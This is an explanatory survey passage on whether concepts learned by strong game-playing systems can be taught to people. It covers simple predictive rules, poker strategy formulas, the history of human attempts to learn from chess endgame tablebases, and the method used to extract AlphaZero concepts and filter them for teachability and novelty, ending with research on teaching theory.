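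AUC(simple) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC(full)) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each class. A γ of 0.5 lowers an AUC of 90 percent only to 85. In the 22 datasets, γ averaged 0.22, which would lower it to about 88.

These results are weaker evidence about superhuman concepts than they appear. The team included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given features, and left out image recognition from pixels. The bail rule also gave judges no new concept, since experts already knew that age and past failures predict future failures. The rule did better partly because it was consistent, whereas some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants and others about half, although they saw similar cases.

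### When a simple accurate model should exist

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues have tried to work out in advance whether a simple model is available. Their central idea is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If the set contains many different models, one of them is more likely to be simple.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with a collection of 100,000 models, at least 1 percent of which are nearly as good as the best. If the simple models were a random sample of 526 from the collection, the chance that none of them was that good would be about 0.5 percent. Real simple models are not a random sample, as the paper acknowledges, so it also proves a version that requires every good complex model to have a simple one close to it. Users often can't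 check whether such conditions hold, but the paper suggests that similar accuracy from several very different learning methods is an indirect sign that they do. In that case, searching for a simple model is probably worth the effort.

Noise helps explain why this happens so often with data about people. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that when outcomes are partly random, complex models fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this and switch to simpler models, a larger share of which perform almost as well as the best one. The team found this larger share in 19 datasets. When they added noise to real data, the best depth for a decision tree fell.

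This suggests that short rules do well in bail decisions partly because so little of the outcome can be predicted. Whether a defendant appears in court may depend on a job offer or an illness that even a complex model couldn't predict from the records. In chess and Go, the position fully determines the result of perfect play. A strong network can keep improving by drawing finer distinctions long after a model of human behaviour would have stopped improving, so a simple rule can lose more accuracy in these games.

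### Short rules for poker

Poker gives a better test because, although the cards are random, a computer can calculate the ideal strategy for a small version of the game. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, used a game with ten cards and a one-dollar pot. The first player bets between zero and three dollars, and the second calls or folds. They generated 100,000 versions with different odds of receiving each card and solved each one for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. A full strategy for the first player has 310 probabilities, one for each card and bet size. The researchers trained decision trees on the solutions and read two rules off a tree with four levels:

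- With a hand that beats between 20 and 80 percent of the opponent's possible hands, check or bet a tiny amount.
- With a hand that beats 95 percent of them, bet everything, provided that at least 10 percent of the opponent's hands are strong.

An example from the paper shows some of what is lost. When all cards are equally likely, the equilibrium bets $1.80 with the highest card, while the second rule bets $3. The equilibrium also bluffs with the lowest card, which neither rule includes. Trees with up to five levels, which contain more than these two rules, still let a perfect opponent win an extra 9 to 21 cents a hand. Ganzfried and Yusuf consider this low because the maximum is $3, but it is a substantial share of a $1 pot.

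Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, measured more directly how much accuracy is lost by using a simple rule, in this case for how often to call a bet. Players traditionally use the minimum defence frequency (MDF), which is P / (b + P) for a pot of P and a bet of b. A bluffer loses b when the opponent calls and wins P when the opponent folds, so bluffing stops being profitable once the opponent calls with this probability. MDF ignores which player tends to have the better cards, so the researchers added the bettor's range advantage (RA), the probability that the bettor has the better hand, with ties counting as half. They compared formulas on 300,000 solved games. The typical errors below are the square roots of the formulas' mean squared errors.

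| Rule for how often to call | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MDF | 9.3 |
| MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25 | 6.9 |
| The same, but never above MDF | 5.7 |
| 0.904 × MDF − 0.495 × RA + 0.261 | 5.5 |
| A quadratic formula with six coefficients | 3.8 |

Ganzfried and Chiswick recommend the third rule. If the opponent bets the size of the pot, MDF is 0.5, and with a range advantage of 0.8 the player should call 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 35 percent of the time. Rounding the coefficients to memorable numbers raised the error from 5.5 to 6.9 points. Adding the phrase "never above MDF", which describes the structure of the problem and is much easier to remember than extra decimal places, removed most of the increase.

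The errors are in how often the player calls, not in how much money the player loses, and the game has only ten cards and no raises. The player also has to estimate the range advantage at the table, which may introduce larger errors than the rounding. None of these studies taught anyone the rules. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), a later paper on compact strategies for whole families of games, still lists experiments with people as future work. The poker results therefore show that short, fairly accurate descriptions exist, but not that players who learn them make better decisions.

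## Chess endgame tables: perfect play that people tried to turn into rules

Chess allows a stricter test than poker. In an endgame, when few pieces remain, a computer can find the correct result and the best moves in every position. It stores them in a tablebase, a table for one endgame, such as king and queen against king and rook. People have been trying to learn from these tables since the 1970s. They have turned some into methods a player can remember, but others contain long winning sequences that specialists have studied closely and still cannot explain.

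### Building a table backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first tables, for queen against rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes his method. The program lists every arrangement of the four pieces and marks with a 0 each one where Black is checkmated. It then takes back one White move from each of these positions and marks the results with a 1, because White can mate from there in one move. Next it takes back a Black move. A position gets a 2 only if every legal Black move leads to a marked position, since otherwise Black can escape. The program repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark.

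The computation took half a day on a mainframe. The highest mark was 61 half-moves, so the longest win takes 31 moves. Unmarked positions are draws or wins for the side with the rook.

Friedel gives the number of positions as 1.9 million, and Michie (1985) gives four million in *Human Window on the World*. Both are probably right. The two kings can be placed in 462 ways, not counting mirror images and rotations, and the queen and rook can each stand on any of 64 squares, which makes 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 arrangements. Counting each one twice, once with White to move and once with Black, gives about 3.8 million.

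A program with the table plays perfectly by looking up the positions it can move to and choosing the one with the best number. Neither the program nor the table contains ideas such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board or keeping the queen out of range of the rook. A person who consults the table learns which moves are best and how long the win will take, but not why those moves are best.

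### Queen against rook and the human window

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against Thompson's table. Masters can normally win this ending against any human, but Berliner and Day failed repeatedly. In Michie's account, quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the two masters then asked for the key ideas behind the defence, and neither Thompson nor his program could give them any.

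Michie argued that the same perfect play can take many forms, which differ in how much they store and how much they calculate. The table is at one extreme. Anyone could look up moves in it if it were printed like a telephone directory, but the entries would make no sense to them. An exhaustive search from the rules of chess is at the other extreme. It is easy to understand but impossible for a person to carry out. The human window lies between the two, where a person can both understand the method and use it.

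Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program that could fall inside the window. One groups positions by shared features and recommends a move for each group. The other divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only far enough to reach the next goal, which takes much less searching than looking ahead to the end. Suppose a win takes 30 moves by each side and only two moves are worth considering at every turn. A search to the end covers 2^60 lines, or about a billion billion. If a player can split the win into ten stages of three moves by each side, each stage has 2^6 = 64 lines, and the total is 640.

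Michie cared about this mainly because people have to supervise machines. He cited a Dutch steel company, Hoogovens, that put a rolling mill under computer control in the 1970s and kept its operators on to override the computer in an emergency. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have. Michie wanted researchers to find out, for each task, whether a human window exists, and he chose chess endgames to study the question.

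Humans do seem able to learn a method for winning with queen against rook. Walter Browne, a grandmaster who was US champion several times, failed to win one of the two hardest positions within the 50 moves that the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move. According to the encyclopaedia article *Computer chess*, he then studied the ending and returned a week later to play a position that the queen can win in 30 moves. He captured the rook on move 50, just in time. Friedel describes a faster learner, 14-year-old Peter Leko, who went wrong against the computer one evening while staying at Friedel's house. Leko worked out a strategy in bed in the dark and won without a mistake at breakfast. World champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had failed in a hurried attempt after a tournament round.

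These are anecdotes about exceptionally strong players, but after study both won positions that they or their peers had previously failed to win, and neither had to memorise the table. Browne took 50 moves, which shows that a player can waste 20 and still win, so learning to win with the queen is much easier than learning to play perfectly.

### Two bishops against a knight

John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, made the most thorough attempt to learn from a table. He had earlier claimed to have mastered king and rook against king and knight, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him in 1980, he made no inaccurate moves. He then looked for an ending that might be too hard for any person, and chose two bishops against a knight.

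Players had long considered this ending a draw. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive formation, or fortress, with the knight diagonally next to a corner and the king beside it, and nobody knew how to break it by force. At Roycroft's suggestion, Thompson computed the table in 1983. The side with the bishops wins nearly all of its roughly 250 million positions, but winning the knight or giving mate can take up to 66 moves, so some wins exceed the 50-move limit.

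Roycroft described his experiment in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). Michie and Hayes-Michie include it with their own report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988). He first prepared with very little access to the table, then played the side with the bishops in ten test positions against its perfect defence. He won eight, but his move efficiency, which indicates how closely a player keeps to the shortest possible win, was 38 percent. So he usually knew how to win but took a very roundabout route.

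He could then explore as many variations as he liked with the table, looking up all the best moves and the number of moves left for any position. In a second test of ten positions, he won seven and abandoned two, and one game was void. His efficiency rose to 51.4 percent.

Free access to the table seems to have made Roycroft's play more efficient, but it did not make him win more often. He won seven of nine valid games with it, about the same rate as the eight of ten he had won before. With so few positions, one lucky game could change the comparison, and the efficiency figures also depend on how one treats the abandoned games. Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that Roycroft could not master the whole ending but achieved at least partial mastery. What he learned did transfer, since he won new positions in an ending that most players thought was a draw. It is less clear how much of this came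 from the table, because he was already winning most games before he could consult it freely.

Roycroft's own description of a win of maximum length shows where his understanding ran out. He divided it into five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | up to 12 moves |
| 2 | Black retreats from the centre into the fortress | 14 moves |
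| 3 | White reaches one of only four positions that force the black king out for good | 8 moves |
| 4 | Black tries again and again to rebuild the fortress elsewhere | more than 20 moves |
| 5 | Black loses the knight at the edge of the board | 12 moves |

The third phase is close to ideal for teaching, because a player can memorise four positions and aim for one of them. The fourth phase is the longest, at about a third of the win, and no textbook covered it. Roycroft wrote that it was marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". A student can learn from the best available description what Black is trying to do, but very little about how White should prevent it.

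Roycroft invented concepts to fill some of the gaps, including the "box" and the "pseudo-fortress". The name "pseudo-fortress" suggests a formation like Kling and Horwitz's fortress but weaker. Such names can help a player treat several pieces as one chunk. But Roycroft still could not explain some optimal moves, even when he knew from the table that they were right.

### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

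Michie and the psychologist Jean Hayes-Michie next studied queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be even harder. Roycroft wrote to 13 masters and endgame analysts, including the grandmasters John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. He enclosed a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked to remain anonymous.

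One of the three saw no distinct phases, only recurring features, such as the queen often moving suddenly to a distant square from which it controls important points. Another divided the game at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving the black pieces into a pen while the white king, as the shepherd, looks on. The two who found phases did not agree on any boundary, though they should have agreed on at least one if the game had natural stages that a trained observer could see.

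In the most detailed reply, the writer recognised every manoeuvre in the game, such as pins and attacks from two sides, but could not see how a player would find them in the right order. He suspected there was no organised pattern to find. He also wondered whether the phases that people invent for teaching are "really there", but thought invented patterns could be good enough to win with. He pointed out that a player needs only an organised procedure, not the shortest win.

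We can conclude little from the ten masters who did not reply. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the complexity had awed them, but they may just have been busy. The three replies were also based on a single game, and one example of a pattern doesn't show which features matter. The master who wrote the long reply asked for more examples, and without them his suspicion is only an expert's guess.

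He inferred from the table that, with a few trivial exceptions, Black can draw only by reaching a particular fortress, which the Italian writer Giambattista Lolli had analysed in the 1760s. Players had not known whether the ending was otherwise a win. With this knowledge, White will keep trying to win where they might previously have agreed to a draw, and knows which formation to prevent. The rule can be taught in one sentence, but it leaves most of the 71 moves unexplained.

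Michie's group also hoped that programs could find the missing concepts by themselves. Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards) worked on deciding which positions with two kings and a rook are legal, given only the squares that the pieces stood on. When a user entered two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, CIGOL proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent". The program had found a real concept in raw data, but it was one that every beginner knows, and the problem was much simpler than the endgame of queen against two bishops. Researchers later tested whether people could learn from logic rules that similar programs had produced.

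### Nunn's books and the exceptions to rules

Nunn later wrote the best-known attempt to explain the tables to players, a three-book series published in 1992, 1994 and 1995. The books cover rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, call the series ground-breaking and count more than 20 types of ending in it. Nunn was confident that further work would explain endgames "in more human friendly terms".

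Nunn (1993) discusses how databases can serve people, including by letting them explore an ending interactively to extend its theory. Positions of mutual zugzwang, in which whichever side has to move is worse off for it, are especially useful for this. A program can search the whole table for them, and there are sometimes very few. One of the three masters who replied to Roycroft had been told that queen against two bishops has only one. White has a king on h5 and a queen on e8, and Black has a king on g7 and bishops on f5 and f6. White wins if Black has to move, but otherwise the game is a draw. A player who remembers such a position can use it as a prototype, knowing several moves ahead what to aim for and what to avoid.

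The books partly succeeded. They gave players reliable verdicts and worked examples, chosen and explained by a strong player, for endings that earlier textbooks had got wrong. But they do not contain complete rules that could replace the tables, and nobody seems to have measured how much better their readers play.

Complete rules are difficult to write even for king and pawn against king, one of the simplest endings. In about 76 percent of the positions where Black is to move and White can win, White only has to run the pawn up the board. The remaining wins depend on finer points. For example, with White's king on d1 and pawn on c3 and Black's king on f8, White wins by moving the king to c2 but only draws by moving it to d2. A short rule covers most of the table, but most of the full description is needed for the last few percent. Haworth and Velliste report that programmers found it remarkably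 hard to finish a correct set of rules for this ending, because the rules still missed some positions however many they added.

### An ordered list of goals for bishop and knight

Writers who don't try to reproduce the table's moves can do much better. Matej Guid, Martin Možina and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana showed this in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), for king, bishop and knight against a lone king. Beginners' textbooks always include this ending, yet even strong players sometimes fail to win it. White can force mate only in a corner of the colour the bishop moves on, so Black heads for one of the other two corners.

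An expert and a learning program wrote the rules together. The program picked a position that its current rules handled badly and prompted the expert to say what White should try to achieve there and why. The expert answered in ordinary chess terms, for example that White should confine the black king. The program turned this reason into a rule and searched the table for counterexamples, positions where White could reach the goal but would end up further from mate. If it found one, the expert had to make the reason more precise. The program used the table to test explanations that the expert supplied.

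The result was an ordered list of goals with the most advanced, checkmate, at the top. The player goes down the list to the first goal they can achieve within a few moves, achieves it, and starts again from the top. Each goal therefore needs only a short search, as in the second kind of program that van Emden and Vellino describe.

One goal is to block the black king's path to the wrong corner. Suppose White has a king on f6, a knight on f7 and a light-squared bishop on e4, and Black has a king on f8. The wrong corner is h8. The white king guards e7 and g7 and protects the knight, so the black king can move only to e8 or g8. White moves the bishop to h7, which attacks g8. Black has to go to e8, towards a8, where White can force mate. The knight no longer has to guard h8, so it can help drive the king along the edge. To find the bishop move, a player has to know the goal and check a handful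 of squares, but does not have to see the mate, which is still many moves away.

A program following the list forced checkmate from all 100 test positions, in an average of 32 to 38 moves. Perfect play never takes more than 33 moves in this ending, so the program wasted some moves, but its average was well within the 50-move limit.

The list replaced a table of about 1.9 million arrangements and preserved every win in this test, with some loss of speed. Roycroft's low efficiency therefore looks less like failure, since he also gave up speed for a method he could remember.

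Guid and colleagues did not test the lesson on students, although chess teachers judged it suitable for teaching. A program carried out the rules, and it never forgot a goal or overlooked a reply, whereas a student short of time might do either. In related work on king and rook against king, grandmasters rated how human the rules' play looked, but a method can produce natural-looking moves and still be hard to learn. The bishop-and-knight ending was also a favourable case because players had known the general plan for centuries, so the expert already had most of the concepts that the program required. Nobody had a comparable plan for the fourth phase of two bishops against a knight.

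### Tables with seven and eight pieces

Tables have since grown far larger than the ones Roycroft and Nunn worked with. By the 1990s, a computer had found a position with six pieces that takes 243 moves to win. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced the first free set of tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, made by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. In the discussion under the post, one user gives the number of positions as 423,836,835,667,331, and another calculates that the files use only about 0.3 bits for each. This extremely efficient compression doesn't help a human reader, because the software saves space by exploiting statistical regularities that need not correspond to any idea about chess.

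In February 2026, Lichess added tables for a large subset of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice. Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on endgame tables for more than 20 years, produced them with Niklas Fiekas. Lichess' *Op1* gives their size as 63 tebibytes. That is about 1.5 million times the 45 megabytes a player could take in over 10,000 hours of study. A developer said on the TalkChess forum, in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), that work on some nine-piece tables was already under way.

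Anyone with an internet connection can look up the best move in these positions for free. Friedel, who watched Thompson's first table defeat grandmasters, calls the play of programs with the larger tables "completely incomprehensible". The size of the tables doesn't prove him right, because a short rule can sometimes replace a large table, as Bouton's rule does for Nim. But the method that worked for bishop and knight needs an expert who can say what White should be trying to do, and there may be no such expert for the longest of the new wins.

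## How concepts are extracted from AlphaZero and filtered for teachability

AlphaZero's play poses the same problem, since no expert can explain the parts that are new to people. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for concepts in the network's internal activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. The search produces far more candidates than a grandmaster could study, and many are familiar ideas or specific to a single position. Two filters discard most candidates. The first keeps concepts that a weaker network can learn from examples, and the second keeps those that seem to be missing from human games.

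### AlphaZero's network and its search

AlphaZero's network receives a position as 7,616 numbers and passes it through 19 blocks of layers. The last block produces the list of 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. One branch of the network turns this list into a probability for each move, called the policy, and another turns it into an estimate of the game's result, called the value.

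AlphaZero also looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows one line of moves at a time, favouring moves with a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has rarely tried. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the position, and the program updates its estimates for every move in that line. After many repetitions, the program has usually visited the strongest moves most often. The search therefore records the best line it found for both sides, along with many lines it rated lower.

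To avoid rediscovering ordinary chess, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo rating points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61 percent in a match between them. They kept positions in which the two versions preferred different moves (3,974 positions in the 2023 version of the paper). If a concept explains the stronger version's choice in such a position, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training. It seems to learn most familiar concepts earlier. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts became detectable in the network around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

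### Finding a concept vector

Each search for a concept starts from one position and compares AlphaZero's chosen line with worse ones. In the 2023 version, the lines are 5 or 10 moves long, counting each side's moves separately. A line counts as worse only if its estimated value is at least 0.20 lower or its visit count at least 10 percent lower, because AlphaZero's choice between two nearly equal lines might be arbitrary.

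Suppose AlphaZero prefers a line because it makes its pieces more active. If the network represents activity in a simple way, there should be a set of weights that gives each position in the chosen line a higher score than the position at the same depth in a worse line. The score is a weighted sum, which means multiplying each of the 16,384 numbers by its weight and adding the results. Schut and colleagues look for the smallest weights that do this:

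minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

Here v is the list of weights, or concept vector, and T is the length of the chosen line. The list z⁺(t) encodes the position after t moves of that line, and z⁻(t, j) encodes the position at the same depth in a worse line that branches off after j moves. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The team minimises it to meet its requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant, because doing so tends to make most weights exactly zero. For something that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

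Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as printed, since 0 ≥ 0, and no other vector has a smaller norm. A working version needs a margin, so the example below requires the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the worse line at every step. Suppose a position takes only three numbers to encode, and the two lines look like this:

| Step | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
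| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | (3, 1, −2) |
| 2 | (5, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |
| 3 | (6, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen line at all three steps. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give the chosen line scores of 2, 2.5 and 3, and the worse line scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 2, so the gap is always at least 1. The weights (0.6, 0.1, 0) also work, but they add up to a norm of 0.7 instead of 0.5. No weights with a norm below 0.5 can work, because the largest difference at step 2 is 2, so the gap there would be less than 1. The solution therefore uses only the first number. If that number measured how freely White's pieces can move, the concept would be something like piece activity.

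With 16,384 weights and at most a few dozen inequalities, the actual problem has a vast number of solutions. The sparsest one may reflect a real idea or something peculiar to the position. Adding worse lines that branch off at different points rules out some solutions, but it is more important to check whether the same vector satisfies the inequalities in other positions. Positions that pass this check serve as the concept's prototypes.

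In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 so it can regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

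The researchers also built a graph of how the new vectors relate to known chess concepts. The graph linked one concept to how much space White controls and to recapturing material, but they concede that it is not immediately clear what two of that concept's prototypes have in common. A vector can therefore pick out a group of positions before anyone can say what unites them. Similarly, the masters Roycroft consulted recognised the queen's manoeuvres without seeing an overall pattern.

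The method found good vectors from little data for concepts that people had already labelled. But some concepts don't correspond to a single set of weights. Suppose a plan is good when exactly one of two features is present. Both weights must be positive for either feature alone to raise the score, so a position with both features scores highest, even though the plan is bad there. The weights can capture this concept only if the network has already combined the two features into one number. The method also looks for one vector to explain a plan, though a plan may involve several concepts at once.

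The inequalities also don't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves. Any quantity that tends to rise along good lines could satisfy them, including one that tracks how likely AlphaZero is to win. Almost any position would be a prototype for such a vector, and the prototypes would have little in common beyond good play. A student would probably learn no more from them than from other positions, which is one reason to test candidate concepts by teaching them.

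### The teachability filter

The student is a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in training. It must have already learned chess, because a small set of prototypes could not teach the whole game, but it should not have learned the concept yet. To find such a checkpoint, Schut and colleagues measure each one's overlap with the teacher, the share of prototypes for which both give the highest probability to the same move. They pick the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2.

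They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. For each training position, they adjust the student's parameters to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its move probabilities and the teacher's:

KL(teacher, student) = Σ P(move) × log₂(P(move) / Q(move))

P is the teacher's probability for a move, Q is the student's, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a position has three moves, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent and the student gives 20, 50 and 30 percent. The divergence is 0.84 bits. If training brings the student to 60, 25 and 15 percent, the divergence falls to 0.03 bits, and the student's most probable move is now the same as the teacher's. The final score depends only on the overlap in the test positions, so memorising the training positions would not raise it.

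To test whether students improved just because their teacher was stronger, Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster on unseen prototypes of that concept than the students trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. In the 2023 version of the paper, the upper end was 100,000.

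The students that learned from prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept, perhaps because prototypes are unusually instructive positions. A stricter control uses prototypes of a randomly chosen vector, which come from the same selection procedure. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would lead to no improvement, which suggests that the benefit depends on having a meaningful vector and not just on how they select positions.

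The filter removes 97.6 percent of the candidates. In the paper, this figure results from requiring a student with an overlap below 0.2, and the main text sets no minimum improvement for a concept to pass. Many of the rejected concepts may therefore have failed because the available student already knew them too well. If so, the figure mostly measures how many candidates were too basic. It doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable even to another network.

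### The novelty filter

A teachable concept may still be one that every master knows. Schut and colleagues could not ask players about each candidate, and almost any idea would have sounded familiar when described in words. So they ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and compared which directions in the list of 16,384 numbers each collection covered.

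The rank of a collection is the number of independent directions it covers. The lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. The team used rank as a rough indication of how many concepts a collection contains. With 17,184 positions in each collection, the rank at layer 19 was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5 percent higher. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy branch, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. Two smaller layers in between showed little or no difference, so the team searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23.

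AlphaZero's games might have a higher rank than human games simply because they contain a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues checked this by computing the rank of the network's input, which was 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. But there are only 736 ways to place a single piece on the board, because pawns never stand on the first or last row. Ranks this close to 736 may show only that nearly every piece appears on nearly every square in both collections. The collections could still differ greatly in how they combine the pieces, so the check is weaker than it seems.

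The filter itself tests each vector separately. It rebuilds the vector from the k main directions of the human games, does the same with the k main directions of AlphaZero's games, and compares the errors:

novelty score = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

For example, a concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8), with (1, 0) as the main direction of human games and (0, 1) as that of AlphaZero's games. With k = 1, the human games can reconstruct only the 0.6 component, which leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's games reconstruct the 0.8 component and leave an error of 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28, which is positive, so the concept counts as novel at k = 1. To pass the filter, a concept needs a positive score for every value of k that the team tried. Using the same k for both collections ensures that a concept doesn't score well just because AlphaZero's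 games have a higher rank.

The novelty filter removes 27.1 percent of the concepts that pass the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both, which is less than 2 percent.

The novelty filter measures how AlphaZero's network encodes grandmasters' games, so it is only indirect evidence of what grandmasters know. It would treat a sacrifice as novel even if players knew the idea but avoided it because they couldn't calculate the consequences at the board. It could also reject a real discovery if the concept's vector happened to resemble patterns that are common in human games.

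### Differences between a network student and a person

The 2023 version acknowledges that teaching an AI agent may differ from teaching a person. The student network receives the teacher's probabilities for every legal move and goes through the positions 50 times, while training adjusts its parameters directly. It is also an earlier stage of the same network, so its layers already encode chess much as the teacher's do, and it may have already partly learned the concept. A grandmaster has to learn from a few positions and AlphaZero's preferred lines, and encodes the board differently.

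People have their own advantages, since a grandmaster can work out why a move is good, connect it with games from years ago, and try different explanations until one fits all the examples. The filter can therefore pass concepts that people can't learn and reject some that they could.

### Good examples for machines and for people

The theory of teaching helps explain how much depends on the student. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) define the teaching dimension of a set of concepts as the smallest number of examples that is always enough for a helpful teacher to single out the right one. For this to work, the student has to know which concepts are possible and discard those that don't fit the examples.

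Suppose a student has to learn the cut-off length above which lines count as "long". *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways to learn it. With n random examples, the error is roughly 1/n, so locating the cut-off to within a thousandth of the range of possible lengths takes about 1,000 examples. A student who chooses which lines to ask about can halve the uncertainty each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

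The teaching dimension can also be low for concepts with several conditions. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's result for rules that require certain features to be present or absent. If a rule depends on r of n features, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1. With eight features there are 3^8 = 6,561 such rules, because each feature can be required, forbidden or irrelevant. A teacher can still single out "large and red" with four examples. Two are large red objects that differ in all of the other six features, so those features must be irrelevant. The third is red but not large, and the fourth is large but not red.

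The number of examples needed to teach a concept, called its teaching dimension, depends heavily on what else the student considers possible. Suppose there are 100 objects, and the student knows that the concept contains either exactly one of them or none. If it contains one, the teacher only has to point to that object. If it contains none, the teacher has to go through all 100, because each counterexample rules out only one possibility. Nobody can calculate the teaching dimension for a grandmaster learning AlphaZero's concepts, because nobody can list the ideas the grandmaster would consider.

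The theory also assumes a student with a perfect memory. Two examples just either side of a cut-off are ideal for such a student, but a person may confuse them because they are so similar. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, studied this with lines divided into two categories by length. The category was partly random for lengths near the boundary, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time.

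Their model of a learner compares each new line with the examples it has seen:

P(category A) = (b + S_A)^γ / ((b + S_A)^γ + (b + S_B)^γ)

S_A and S_B are the line's total similarity to the examples in categories A and B, and b represents irrelevant material in memory. The exponent γ represents how much the learner can retrieve from memory when deciding. The team set γ to 4.8 for a learner with limited capacity, based on earlier data from people, and to 48 for one with nearly unlimited capacity. If the evidence for A, b + S_A, is 20 percent greater than the evidence for B, the limited learner chooses A about 71 percent of the time and the other learner chooses it almost every time.

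They then calculated how well each learner would do after studying 20 lines:

| Position of the training lines | Error with limited capacity | Error with nearly unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two groups close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random, on average | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Lines close to the boundary are a perfect lesson for the learner with nearly unlimited capacity, but worse than random examples for the limited learner. When Patil and colleagues trained 600 online participants on the different sets, people did best with the set designed for limited capacity, which consisted of two groups of lines far from the boundary. Judging the length of a line is much simpler than judging a chess position, but grandmasters also have to remember the examples and distinguish between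 them. A concept might pass the teachability filter because a network picks up small differences between prototypes that people would mix up.

Networks can also learn from examples that make no sense to people. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network to convey a rectangle to a student network by showing it two points. When trained together, the networks developed a private code, and the student learned to infer the rectangle from points that had no clear relation to it. In a second version, the researchers first trained the student on random points from inside rectangles, then held it fixed while they trained the teacher. This teacher picked points close to opposite corners, as people tend to do.

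The same change helped with concepts such as "red". The teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one, so that the objects shared only their colour. It followed this strategy 87 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for random examples and 0 percent for the jointly trained teacher.

People gained a little from these lessons. Among 80 online participants, those who saw the teacher's examples classified 76 percent of new images correctly, compared with 71 percent for those who saw random examples. In a harder task with 60 participants, each concept covered two separate ranges of line length. Those who saw the teacher's examples learned 18 percent of these concepts, compared with 8 percent for those who saw random ones. Many seem to have assumed that lines with lengths between those of the two examples also belonged to the concept, although the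 student network had learned in training that they did not.

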